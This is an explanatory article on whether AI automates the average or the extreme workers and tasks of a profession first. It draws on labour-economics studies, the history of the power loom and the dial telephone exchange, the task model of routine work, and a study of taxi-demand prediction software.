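# Does AI automate the median of a profession first, or its tails?

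## What "median" and "tails" mean for a profession

Automation seldom reaches a whole profession in one step. A machine may at first match the weakest practitioners, or the average one, or it may do a few things better than anyone alive while failing at things every beginner can do. Economists have disagreed about which of these patterns AI follows since chatbots built on large language models (AI trained on huge amounts of text) came into wide use at the end of 2022. The answer matters to people choosing a career and to anyone forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If AI automates the hardest work first, a forecaster who waits for it to equal the average practitioner will get the timing wrong.

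People often put the question as "the median or the tails?" Both words are ambiguous, and much of the disagreement comes from that.

### Workers, tasks and output

The median worker in a profession is the one in the middle when its members are ranked by skill. The tails are the weakest and best workers, at the two ends of the ranking. Saying that AI writes as well as an average copywriter places it near the middle of this ranking.

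Tasks, like practitioners, can be ranked, with the simplest and the hardest at the tails. Every practitioner does some of both. A leading solicitor still sends routine letters, and a newly qualified one sometimes gets a case that a judge would find hard. Software that wrote all the routine letters would automate the simple tail of tasks for solicitors at every skill level, without surpassing even the least skilled solicitor overall.

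Difficulty for people is also a poor guide to where AI helps. For *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) gave 1,041 working-age people in the UK three written tasks of increasing complexity in July 2023: improving a badly written email, judging two essays on universal basic income, and answering questions on a dense passage. They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Grades rose by 0.61 standard deviations on the email, 0.41 on the essays and 0.92 on the passage, so they rose least on the middle task. (A standard deviation measures spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Some of that unevenness may come from the participants, who saved the most time on the essays. Researchers call the uneven boundary of AI ability the jagged frontier, because tasks that look equally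 hard to people fall on different sides of it.

Output can also be ranked by value, and the top tail can then be far above the median. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd report that the top 1 per cent of authors on the *New York Times* bestseller list stay there more than 25 times longer than the median author. Several readers objected that this doesn't show a 25-fold difference in talent, because a slightly better book with slightly better marketing can win most of a market in which everyone buys the same few titles. One reader pointed out that almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, while a local landscaping firm does well without the world's best landscaper. The objection seems right, and it implies that AI could write as well as the median novelist without affecting most of the trade's income.

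### How far the best are from the median

The gap between the median worker and the best determines how much further AI has to improve, after matching the median, to match the best. In simple jobs the gap is small. *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025) reviews studies that measured the output of people doing the same job in the same place. Among unionised grocery cashiers, the worker at the 90th percentile (faster than 90 per cent of colleagues) scanned items 21 per cent faster than the worker at the 10th. At a technology-based service firm, the standard deviation of output per hour was about 13 per cent of the average. Gaps in output are often much wider than gaps in pay, so wages are a poor measure of how productive a worker is.

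Differences in output between workers grow with the complexity of the job. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) corrected earlier data for measurement error, which exaggerates the spread, and for the narrow range of people in the samples, which hides some of it. They put the standard deviation of output at about 19 per cent of the average in jobs of low complexity, 32 per cent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 per cent in jobs of high complexity, with larger figures for sales. If output followed a bell curve, the worker at the 99th percentile would produce roughly 1.4, 1.7 and 2.1 times as much as the median worker, respectively. The last figure is the least reliable, since Daniel and Todd note that output in complex jobs, such as attorney or physician, did not appear to follow a bell curve.

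Others think performance almost never follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, gathered 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that performance follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve. One sample covered 25,006 agricultural researchers who had published in the field's top five journals over nine and a half years. A bell curve with the same average and spread would have produced about 35 people with ten or more articles, but there were 460. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, it would have produced 5 with more than ten nominations, but there were 64.

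Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that large departures from a bell curve are in many cases an artefact of measurement. They listed seven conditions that a measure has to meet before it can reveal the shape of performance, including that it cover the full range of performers, use a fixed period and compare people in similar jobs. Where measures came closer to meeting the conditions, a bell curve fitted better. The sample of agricultural researchers fails at least one condition, because it excludes scientists who published nothing in the top five journals. Marritt explains in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think it is* that the top slice of a bell curve looks heavily skewed on its own. Counts add further skew because they cannot fall below zero, have no ceiling, and depend on how many chances a person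 gets.

The critics have the better case about skill, but their argument counts much less against a heavy tail in the value of output, since customers pay for books and discoveries and not for the ability behind them. A reasonable reading is that skill varies moderately in most jobs, with the best workers perhaps one and a half to three times as productive as the median, while the value of output varies far more in a few fields.

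Marritt warns that sorting staff into "top" and "bottom" by a single past rating will misplace many of them, because studies that compare two supervisors' ratings of the same employee imply that about half the variation in ratings is noise. Employees who landed at the bottom through bad luck will tend to get better ratings next time, with or without AI. A study of who gains from AI therefore needs a comparison group that works without it.

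### AI alone, assisted workers, and jobs

Researchers studying AI in a profession measure three different things. The first is how well AI performs alone, which bears on autonomous use, where AI does the work and a person at most checks the result. The second is the performance gap between workers in assisted use, where a person does the work with AI help. This gap can narrow (skill compression) or widen because stronger workers gain more (skill amplification). The third is how many people employers hire, which people, and at what wage.

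None of these settles the others. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that the best-known experiments, most of which found that AI narrows performance gaps, give everybody the same task. In a law firm, the first-year associate drafts memos while the partner looks after clients and strategy, and the associate's tasks are more exposed to AI. The experiments also give each participant a tool and measure what the participant produces, so they cannot measure the effect of a firm's decision to leave a post unfilled. If AI lowers the expertise an occupation requires, more people can also compete for its jobs, and pay may fall even though everyone in the occupation has become more productive.

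### Five workers

Suppose a profession has five members who produce 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 units a day. The median worker produces 8. The table shows what happens under three assumptions about AI.

| | Weakest | Second | Median | Fourth | Best | Best ÷ worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| AI alone makes 8; each worker uses whichever is better | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 1.5 |
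| AI help adds 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent | 4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 13 | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| AI alone makes 13; each worker uses whichever is better | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 1 |

When AI alone makes 8, the weakest worker's output doubles, the best worker's stays the same, and the ratio between them halves. An experimenter would report strong skill compression and large gains for the least skilled. But the two weakest workers are now handing in AI's work, and the median worker adds nothing that AI could not supply. An employer who could run AI unattended could keep only the two strongest workers and lose no output.

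If AI improves further, the gap between workers keeps narrowing. At 10 units the ratio is 1.2, and only the best worker still adds anything. At 13 units the gap is gone, and none of the five workers is needed. In this example, the gap narrows because AI is overtaking the profession from below while the workers are still in their jobs. But AI may stop improving, or clients may want a person to check the work and answer for it, so a narrowing gap alone does not show that workers will be replaced.

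AI can also threaten jobs by amplifying workers' skills. If it helps more skilled workers more, the three strongest together produce 39.4 units, almost as much as all five did without it. If customers want no more than before, the two weakest workers' jobs are at risk even though AI has not matched any of the five.

Formal models support parts of this arithmetic. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025) compares two workers who are better than AI at deciding what to do, and equally good at it, but differ in their other abilities. The gap between them can shrink significantly once AI outperforms the weaker worker by a large enough margin, and the size of that margin depends on how variable their performance is. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, consider AI that only gives advice. If asking takes none of the worker's time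 and a question can pass up through any number of levels, everyone less knowledgeable than AI moves up towards its level, much as in the table's second row. They also find that autonomous AI makes the most knowledgeable humans worse off when it matches their knowledge.

*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) models how AI's effect on freelancers changes direction as the technology improves. AI lowers a freelancer's costs but also takes away part of the market. Up to an inflection point, the savings outweigh the lost work, and each improvement in AI helps freelancers (the "honeymoon phase"). After that point, each improvement hurts them. Data from one online platform, covering May 2022 to October 2023, fit the model. After ChatGPT's release, web developers gained work and translators lost it. After the later release of GPT-4, some markets went from gain to loss and none went the other way.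 However, two releases in under a year are weak evidence for a general rule. The five-worker picture also fits poorly with the finding that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the market than less experienced ones.

### The middle of a profession and the middle of an economy

Economists have a large literature on job polarisation, the growth of high-paid and low-paid jobs while middle-paid jobs shrink. In this literature, "middle" means a band of wages across a whole economy. If computers eliminate a middle-paid occupation, its best members lose their jobs along with its median one, so this isn't evidence that machines overtook the median first.

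Average pay in an occupation is a poor guide to what individual workers in it earn. Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, found that 86 per cent of the rise in US wage inequality between 1973 and 2018 took place within detailed occupations. They also found that workers on middling wages were spread very evenly across occupations, from the worst paid to the best paid.

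A narrower gap within professions need not mean a narrower gap across the economy. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, ChatGPT reduced performance differences within occupational groups in most cases, but not between occupational or educational groups. By contrast, Lichtinger cites a 2026 experiment by Cruces and colleagues in which AI closed about 75 per cent of the gap between adults with and without education beyond high school, though on a single business task.

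### Four candidate answers

Four answers to the question are in circulation, and each has its own ranking and its own outcome in view.

1. AI levels workers up from the bottom. This concerns workers ranked by skill, in assisted use, and the evidence for it is the experiments that found skill compression.

2. AI takes routine middle work first. A routine task is one that follows rules explicit enough to be written into a program. The answer extends to AI what many economists believe earlier computers did to middle-paid jobs, so it concerns kinds of task and whole occupations more than good and bad practitioners.

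3. AI replaces beginners and strengthens the best. This is an answer about jobs and pay. In the model of Ide and Talamàs, less knowledgeable people do routine work and more knowledgeable people handle the exceptions. Autonomous AI with a routine worker's knowledge competes with the least knowledgeable and gives the most knowledgeable cheap staff. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) reaches a similar result by another route: somebody has to check what AI produces, so firms that automate routine work hire fewer people who know more. Lichtinger reports that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed.

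4. AI reaches elite work before ordinary work. Here the ranking is of tasks by difficulty, or of output by value, and the outcome is what AI can do alone.

Some of these answers are compatible. Levelling up and the replacement of beginners can happen in the same profession at the same time. In the table's second row, the weakest worker gains most from AI and is also the first an employer could do without. The claim about elite work is harder to fit into the table, which gives AI a single level of ability. A system that solves problems beyond most of a profession but cannot do an ordinary day's work has no single place among the five workers. To support this answer, researchers would have to find hard and valuable work that AI does alone while the same profession still needs people for routine tasks.

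## Hand-loom weavers and telephone operators

The power loom and the dial telephone exchange provide a first test of these answers, because historians can follow each from its first installation until it had displaced most of the hand work. Both began with plain work in large volumes. Unlike AI in the five-worker example, neither overtook its workers in order from weakest to strongest.

### Why a slow loom paid

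In the 1780s spinning mills made cotton yarn cheap and plentiful in Britain, which increased the demand for weavers. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of hand-loom weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. They worked in their own cottages for manufacturers who supplied the yarn and paid by the piece. In 1768 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817, the weavers' "golden age", their average earnings were 93 per cent higher than they would have been at that ratio.

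Inventors were meanwhile trying to mechanise weaving. Edmund Cartwright spent about £30,000 on power looms from the 1780s without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport, who took out his main patent in 1802, was the first to succeed, but his loom was slow. It averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute over the working day, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. The loom would have made about 27,000 picks in a thirteen-hour factory day, and the hand weaver about 37,000 in the nine and a half hours of actual work that Allen assumes.

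Power looms were profitable because they lowered labour costs. Factory owners hired women to run them and paid them less than hand weavers earned. From 1803 owners could also buy a dressing machine, which coated the lengthwise threads with flour before they went on the loom. Weavers no longer had to stop to do this, so one woman with an assistant could run two looms. The power loom therefore began to displace good hand weavers while it was still much slower than they were, because it only had to produce cloth more cheaply.

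Allen calculates how fast the power loom had to run to undercut hand weavers at different wages. In 1800–17 a piece of printer's cloth, a standard medium-grade cotton, cost about 300 pence when woven by hand. A power loom with a dressing machine could undercut that at 33 picks a minute. If weavers had still been earning 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, the piece would have cost 245 pence and the loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute, which engineers did not reach until shortly before 1822. Allen concludes that without the golden age nobody might have paid for the extra development.

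The predicted 33 picks are close to the 35 that Horrocks's loom achieved, but the match is limited support because, by Allen's account, the earliest looms wove a coarser cloth than the one in the calculation. The later record is more convincing. Power weaving spread fastest after weavers' pay had collapsed in the 1820s, and by then Richard Roberts's improved loom averaged 76 picks, enough to undercut even low-paid hand weavers.

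| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Hand-loom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | about 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | about 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Allen estimates that the share of British cloth woven by power looms rose from about 5 per cent in 1815 to 95 per cent in 1845. The estimates also show that weavers lost pay before they lost work. In 1832, when machines already made more than half the cloth, 227,000 people still worked at hand looms.

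Irish linen is a second test of the role of wages. The power looms that wove cotton could weave linen with only minor changes, yet in the 1840s Ulster manufacturers still used hand weavers, who cost about a shilling a day. Death and emigration during the Famine then cut the supply of labour, wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to install power looms, starting with the coarser cloths. Wages were not the only factor, because another historian, whom Allen cites, found that adoption was slow even then and that linen looms needed further technical adjustment. But what the machine could do doesn't easily explain why it was worth buying in Lancashire and not in Ulster.

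### Which cloth went first

The first power looms wove coarse calico, a plain cotton. In the first two decades of the century, engineers extended them to medium grades such as printer's cloth, and later to finer and finer weaves. In terms of what the looms could do, automation began at the simple tail of the work.

Reports to Parliament in 1839 and 1840, as described in *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, suggest instead that hand work was lasting at both ends of the trade. Hand weavers still made fabrics that customers wanted in small quantities or that changed quickly with fashion, such as Paisley shawls, and observers doubted that anyone could ever invent a machine for these. Hand weavers also made cheap goods, such as blue and white stripes and checks for export, for which they earned so little that a machine saved almost nothing. Power looms made the fabrics in between,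 so automation may seem to have taken the middle first.

That is a fair description of the market in about 1840, but a poor account of the order in which machines became able to do the work. Hand-woven shawls survived because no machine could weave them economically, while cheap checks survived because of low wages. One of the reports said that the power loom could already weave many of the fabrics that hand weavers kept, and that only very low wages kept them at the hand loom. The power loom was partly responsible for those wages, since Allen attributes the fall in weavers' earnings to the fall in the price of cloth. The pattern also did not last, as the 1860 figures show. And "middle" here refers to kinds of cloth, so the pattern doesn't show whether average weavers lost their work before bad or excellent ones.

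One commissioner, W. E. Hickson, reported in 1840 that there were almost as many cotton hand looms as at any earlier time, which seems to conflict with Allen's table. Hickson relied on what people in the trade told him, and Allen's figures for the years after 1832 depend on a later statistician's estimate of the number of weavers, so neither is a proper count. Both could be right if most of the collapse came after the enquiry, in the early 1840s, which is plausible because the number of power looms doubled between 1835 and 1845. Hickson also reported that the young were earning better wages or leaving the trade, while many of the old stayed at the loom with failing sight and no other work to go to. Age and the chance of finding other work evidently had a good deal to do with who remained.

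### Artisans in American factories

Weaving was only one trade, and plain cloth in bulk suited machines unusually well. In American manufacturing as a whole, skilled artisans lost out. *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (Katz and Margo, 2014) describes how factory owners split an artisan's work into steps and gave each step to a special-purpose machine run by a less skilled operative. Making sewing-machine needles took separate machines for cutting, pointing, grooving, bending and several other steps. Factories still needed a few skilled mechanics to look after the equipment. In one sewing-machine factory, 3 of 57 workers made dies and kept the machinery in order.

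Larger factories also needed more managers and clerks. Between 1850 and 1910 the artisans' share of manufacturing jobs therefore shrank while the shares of operatives and white-collar staff grew. Katz and Margo call this "hollowing out", because artisans earned much more than labourers and somewhat less than most white-collar workers. But artisans were also the most skilled people making the goods, so the same change can count as automating the middle of an industry first or the top of a craft first.

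The hollowing out was confined to manufacturing. Katz and Margo find that in the whole economy, the share of low-skill jobs fell, the middle-skill share held steady and the high-skill share grew. People were leaving farm labour, and clerical and sales jobs were multiplying. The result depends partly on classing farmers who ran their own farms as middle-skill workers, but it is a good reason not to infer what happened to a national middle class from what happened to one industry's craftsmen.

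Machines can also get too much of the blame. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode used the US Department of Labor's *Hand and Machine Labor* study of 1899. For several hundred exactly specified products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace shoes, government agents had recorded each operation, who performed it and how long it took, once under old hand methods and once in a modern factory. The department's staff also matched the operations across the two methods. The economists took 4,398 of these matches and classified the workers' job titles by skill. Skilled manual workers accounted for 43 per cent of the time in the average hand operation and 12 per cent in the factory equivalent. In 36 per cent of operations, less skilled workers did a larger share of the work in the factory.

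They then asked how much of this shift came from powered machinery, which factories used in 55 per cent of the operations. A simple comparison gives 7 per cent, but owners mechanised where they expected it to be profitable, which could distort that figure. So an expert on the history of technology, without looking at the study, sorted the verbs describing the hand operations by whether a machine of the time could feasibly have done them ("cutting" and "sewing" could go to a machine, "overseeing" and "finishing" could not). Using this classification to predict mechanisation raises the estimate to 16 per cent. Both estimates are small, and they are too imprecise to tell apart statistically.

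The finer division of labour accounts for much more, about 45 per cent, although Atack and colleagues do not claim that this link is causal. The average worker performed nearly half of the operations on a product in the hand shops and 9 per cent in the factories. A worker who does one step all day needs less training, even with hand tools, and the skilled share of time fell by 24 percentage points in the operations that factories had not mechanised. The study probably overstates the scale of deskilling, since the agents sought out the most modern factories and the most primitive workshops. It is less clear how this selection affects the share due to machines. Someone who listed only the operations that a steam-driven machine could perform would have missed most of what happened to the craftsmen.

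### The dial exchange

The machine that automated telephone operators' work did only one thing, connecting calls. Until the 1910s, nearly every American call went through an operator, almost always a young woman, who plugged a wire into a switchboard. Dial telephones sent electrical pulses that drove switches at the exchange, so callers could make local calls without an operator. Once the equipment was ready, switching to dial service took a few minutes.

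The new equipment did not abolish the whole occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) explain in *Answering the Call of Automation* that exchanges still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. These tasks were more complex and went to better trained, more experienced women. Connecting local calls, a simple and very common task, was automated first, much as the weaving of plain calico had been. The switches replaced the quickest local operator in an exchange as readily as the slowest, so these women were not replaced in any particular order.

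High wages played a smaller part in telephone switching than in weaving. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, tried mechanical switching from 1902, found it no better than operators on cost or performance, and began recommending it for large cities only in 1917. The pressure to automate came from the size of the network. Each new subscriber had to be connectable to every existing one, so the work of switching grew faster than the number of telephones. A city's population predicts whether it adopted dial far better than anything else Feigenbaum and Gross measured, including income and union activity. Hand work became expensive enough to justify a machine in both industries, because of high wages in weaving and mainly because of the number of workers needed in telephony.

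Local telephone companies switched to dial one city at a time, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that were otherwise alike. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in March 1939. Their main sample has about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which adopted dial by 1940, and they used census records to track young women's jobs before and after. When a city adopted dial, the number of young white American-born women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover. These jobs had made up around 2 per cent of the group's employment, but because turnover was high, a much larger share of the women would have held one at some point.

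The next generation of young women found other work, and the share of them in employment did not fall measurably after a city adopted dial. More became typists and secretaries, largely in local industries that had not employed such staff before, and more worked in restaurants. The youngest were the most likely to take restaurant jobs, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, though their data could not rule out a change of 10 per cent either way. In cities where the early years of the Great Depression were worst, employment did fall after the switch, so the recovery seems to have depended on other employers being able to hire.

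Women already working as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to follow operators from one census to the next, even if they married and changed their surname, and compared them with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators whose city had adopted dial were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The switch also made operators over 25 about 7 points less likely to be working at all.

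Experience gave these women little protection. In cities without dial, operators aged 16 to 20 were 17 percentage points more likely than their matched neighbours to be operators a decade later, and dial removed about 5 of those points. For operators over 25 the figures were 40 and 14. The proportional loss was similar, roughly three in ten for the youngest and a little over a third for the oldest, even though the remaining calls were the ones that required experience. Women aged 16 to 25 made up 68 per cent of operators in the telephone industry in 1920 but only 28 per cent by 1940. Automation had made it an older woman's job mainly by reducing the hiring of young women, though many older operators lost their jobs too.

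## Clerks and taxi drivers

Dial switching automated one simple, very common task. Computers later automated such tasks in offices, shops and factories, because they can carry out any procedure that someone can write as a program. Economists used that fact to explain which jobs were shrinking. Their theory explained changes in employment well, but was less successful at explaining changes in pay.

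### Tasks with rules

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) explained how computers change people's work by looking at which tasks computers can do. In their theory, which economists call the task model, computers replace people in routine tasks but not in tasks whose rules nobody can state. Routine tasks include moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line and the calculations that bookkeepers and cashiers used to do. In 2003, the examples of tasks without stated rules included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque. Most adults do both easily, but nobody could explain how in enough detail for a programmer to write the rules.

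In its simplest form the model is one equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine work by people, C is work by computers, N is non-routine work by people, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much non-routine work counts. R and C are added together, so an employer can freely swap one for the other. Employers therefore won't pay a person more for a unit of routine work than a computer costs to do it, and as computers get cheaper, pay for that unit falls too. Non-routine work becomes more valuable because each hour of it has more routine work to build on. For example, a lawyer who can search a complete bibliography in minutes does better research. If β is one half, four times as much routine input doubles the value of an extra hour of non-routine work.

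Autor and colleagues tested the model on official descriptions of American jobs from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s people did less and less routine work, and the decline was concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Routine work also declined among people with the same job title. They estimate that the model accounts for 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

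Clerks, secretaries and machine operators, who earned middling wages, spent much of their day on routine tasks. Managers and professionals, who earned more, solved problems and dealt with people. Many of the worst-paid jobs, such as cleaning, consisted of physical work that needs little training but that nobody could reduce to rules. If computers take over routine tasks, the number of jobs in the middle of the pay scale should fall.

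The OECD's *What is happening to middle-skill workers?* reports that the share of employment in middle-paid occupations across its member countries fell by more than 11 percentage points between 1994–96 and 2016–18. The high-skill share rose by 9 points, which implies a rise of about two points in the low-skill share. In *Explaining Job Polarization*, Goos, Manning and Salomons found the same pattern in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010, and attributed much of it to technology that replaces routine work and to firms moving work abroad.

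Growth in the worst-paid jobs is the weak part of the case for polarisation. An analysis of four European countries on VoxEU counted the entire workforce, including farm workers, from the early 1990s to 2015. The best-paid fifth of jobs grew by 9 to 12 points in every country, but the worst-paid jobs lost 3 to 5 points everywhere except the UK, so on that count only the UK was polarising and the others were upgrading. The nineteenth-century American figures also depend on how economists treat farmers. Middle-paid jobs are also not always routine. The OECD's examples of middle-skill jobs include truck driving, which was not a routine task under the 2003 definition.

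### Two kinds of clerk

The theory explains pay less well. If computers make routine work cheap, wages in routine jobs should fall, but they did not fall consistently. Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* that the effect on wages depends on which of a job's tasks the machine removes.

They begin from the fact that a job is a bundle of tasks, and the worker must do all the tasks that machines don't. Some are expert tasks, which need more training than the job's average task, and the rest are supporting tasks. A person can do any task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it, so the remaining task that requires the most expertise determines who can take the job.

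If software removes the supporting work in a job, the people who do it spend more of their time on the hard part, produce more and earn more. Fewer people can do the work that remains, so employment falls relative to other jobs. If software removes the hard part instead, people who could not have done the job before can enter it, so employment rises and pay drops. The same task can be the hard part of one job and supporting work in another, so one piece of software can have both effects at once.

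The formal version puts tasks on a scale of expertise from 0 to 1. Generic tasks that anybody can do but machines cannot, such as greeting customers, are below zero. Machines do every task between 0 and the current level of automation, I. If an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6, its pay keeps rising as I goes from 0.1 towards 0.6, because machines take over more of the easier work. When I reaches 0.6, machines take over the last expert task, anyone can do what is left, and pay drops at once to the unskilled wage. This result holds only if machines are productive enough and customers buy much more of a service when it gets cheaper. Qiao, Rui and Xiong found a similar honeymoon phase among freelancers.

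In this model, everyone who qualifies for an occupation produces the same amount in it, so the model is relevant to the tails of tasks but not the tails of workers.

Autor and Thompson illustrate the idea with two kinds of clerk whose work computers changed heavily. (Pay is per hour and adjusted for inflation.)

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks open to automation | recording transactions, reconciling bank statements | checking stock against specifications, compiling inventories, computing prices |
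| Tasks left | solving problems, making decisions | counting, stocking, weighing |
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by about a third, and their average pay rose by 39 per cent. Stock clerks, who had earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, nearly tripled in number, and their pay fell by 13 per cent. A task exposure score, which measures how much of a job a technology could do, would have been similar for both groups.

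### Forty years of job descriptions

Two cases prove little, since trade in the goods that stock clerks handle may have grown. Autor and Thompson therefore compared the tasks of 303 American occupations in two government catalogues, one from 1977 and one from 2018. The catalogues describe the same task in different words, so Autor and Thompson used a language model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They treated two tasks as the same if their lists were close enough, and set the cut-off by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They counted a 1977 task with no match in 2018 as dropped from the job, such as a file clerk's operation of a keypunch machine, and a 2018 task with no match in 1977 as new.

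Measuring expertise was harder. Autor and Thompson scored each task by the words in its description, on the theory that specialists coin words for things that outsiders seldom discuss. A word counts as expert if it is rare and turns up mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because it nearly always appears in economics, but "pernicious" does not, because although it is rare, it turns up in every subject. Some of the scores are odd. Singing a cappella scores far above monitoring the arrival, refuelling and departure of aircraft, and among managers the higher-scoring jobs tend to pay less, which they put down to vague phrases like "improve efficiency" in the descriptions of executive jobs. The method still works on average. In 2018 occupations one standard deviation higher on the scale paid roughly 36 per cent more, and much of the link remains after controlling for workers' education.

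The results mostly follow the theory. Pay rose in occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones, and fell relative to other jobs in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones. A rise of one standard deviation in a job's expertise went with about 18 per cent more pay. For a given number of tasks, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 per cent less employment over a decade. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that gained tasks grew in both employment and pay.

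To address the puzzle about routine work, Autor and Thompson asked how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks had vanished in 1977. Routine tasks actually fell from 50 to 32 per cent of the total by 2018. The occupations split almost evenly between those that stood to gain expertise and those that stood to lose it, and relative pay rose in the first group and fell in the second. Averaged together, the two groups show no consistent change in routine pay. In slides with the same title, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks and payroll clerks, who were at the 28th and 33rd percentiles of pay in 1980. Removing all routine work would have raised the expertise of the accounting clerk's job by about two standard deviations and lowered that of the payroll clerk's job by as much.

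The evidence on employment is less firm. In the test based on routine tasks, the predicted fall in jobs is statistically clear only after the two economists leave out four occupations that collapsed, including telephone operators. They explain that the model assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. That is a fair reason to exclude them, but it also means the model cannot describe cases where a machine takes over nearly the whole job.

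Autor and Thompson also allow that accounting clerks may have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them, regardless of the supply of qualified people. Higher average pay need not mean that any particular clerk got a rise. If the least skilled clerks left, the average would go up even if nobody's pay changed. Autor and Thompson tried to separate the two effects, but their data were too imprecise. We can't tell from the occupational averages whether the weaker or the stronger clerks lost out.

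### Knowing the streets

In taxi driving, by contrast, machines took over the hard part first. Most adults can drive, but a good taxi driver also knew the streets, which took years to learn. Finding the best route through a map follows explicit rules, and in 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane mentioned on-board computers that direct taxis. Satellite navigation then gave any driver a passable version of that knowledge. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson describes the result as "lower wages, but many more drivers".

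By Autor and Thompson's figures, the United States had 1.4 times as many taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 as in 1980, and about 3.5 times as many by 2018. Their real hourly pay did not fall, and despite the large influx it grew only slightly less than other workers' pay. It was 12 per cent above its 1980 level in 2000, compared with 13 per cent for other workers, and 16 per cent above it in 2018, compared with 20 per cent. Navigation software can't explain all of the growth in driver numbers, because ride-hailing companies such as Uber also arrived between 2000 and 2018 and made it much easier to start driving for money.

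Street knowledge also helps drivers find their next passenger. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) studies AI Navi, a program that used recent driving records to predict demand in Yokohama and showed drivers a route where they were likely to find a passenger. Its developer gave it free to about 500 of the city's 8,842 company taxi drivers for most of December 2019. Drivers could switch it on or off, and the study used records of 62,309 searches by 520 drivers. Drivers in the sample spent 58 per cent of their working time looking for passengers.

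A simple comparison makes the program look harmful. The average search took 15.6 minutes with it on and 11.7 with it off, because drivers turned to it when business was slow. Kanazawa and colleagues therefore compared each driver only with themselves, adjusting for the district and the exact hour. After these adjustments, slack demand no longer predicted who switched the program on. As a further check, they used how unfamiliar the driver was with the last passenger's drop-off point, which the driver doesn't choose, and got nearly the same answer, though the study was still not a randomised experiment.

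Searches were about 5 per cent shorter with the program on. The economists ranked drivers by how quickly they had found passengers in October and November, before the trial. Searches were 7.4 per cent shorter for the bottom third and 6.1 per cent shorter for the middle third. For the top third the effect was close to zero, though the estimate is imprecise. The gap between the top and bottom thirds narrowed by 14 per cent. Because the study compares each driver with themselves in the same month, the result does not come from unlucky drivers returning to their usual form.

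This is skill compression in assisted use, and it matches the five-worker example, in which AI works at a fixed level and lifts everyone below it. The program seems to have forecast demand better than the median driver and about as well as the good ones. Good drivers followed its routes about as often as the others did (64 per cent of the time, against 62), so they weren't ignoring it. But most of the gap between good drivers and the others remained. Part of a driver's skill is separate from forecasting demand, such as stopping first in line at a red light, where people on the pavement can see the taxi, or not driving behind another empty one.

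The program saved weaker drivers just under a minute per search, perhaps too little to notice. Drivers used it on only 5 per cent of searches, and 319 of the 520 never tried it. If everyone had used it, some of this gain might have disappeared, because drivers would have been competing for the same passengers.

### Driving itself

Neither tool automated the driving. Kanazawa and colleagues explain in a footnote that they expected this to take longer because a program that predicts demand needs tidy information, such as where passengers are, while a program that drives has to cope with whatever is on the road. Autor, Levy and Murnane had made a related point, that engineers can often automate a manual task by controlling the surroundings instead of making the machine flexible. Factories can do this by fencing off robots, which isn't possible on city streets.

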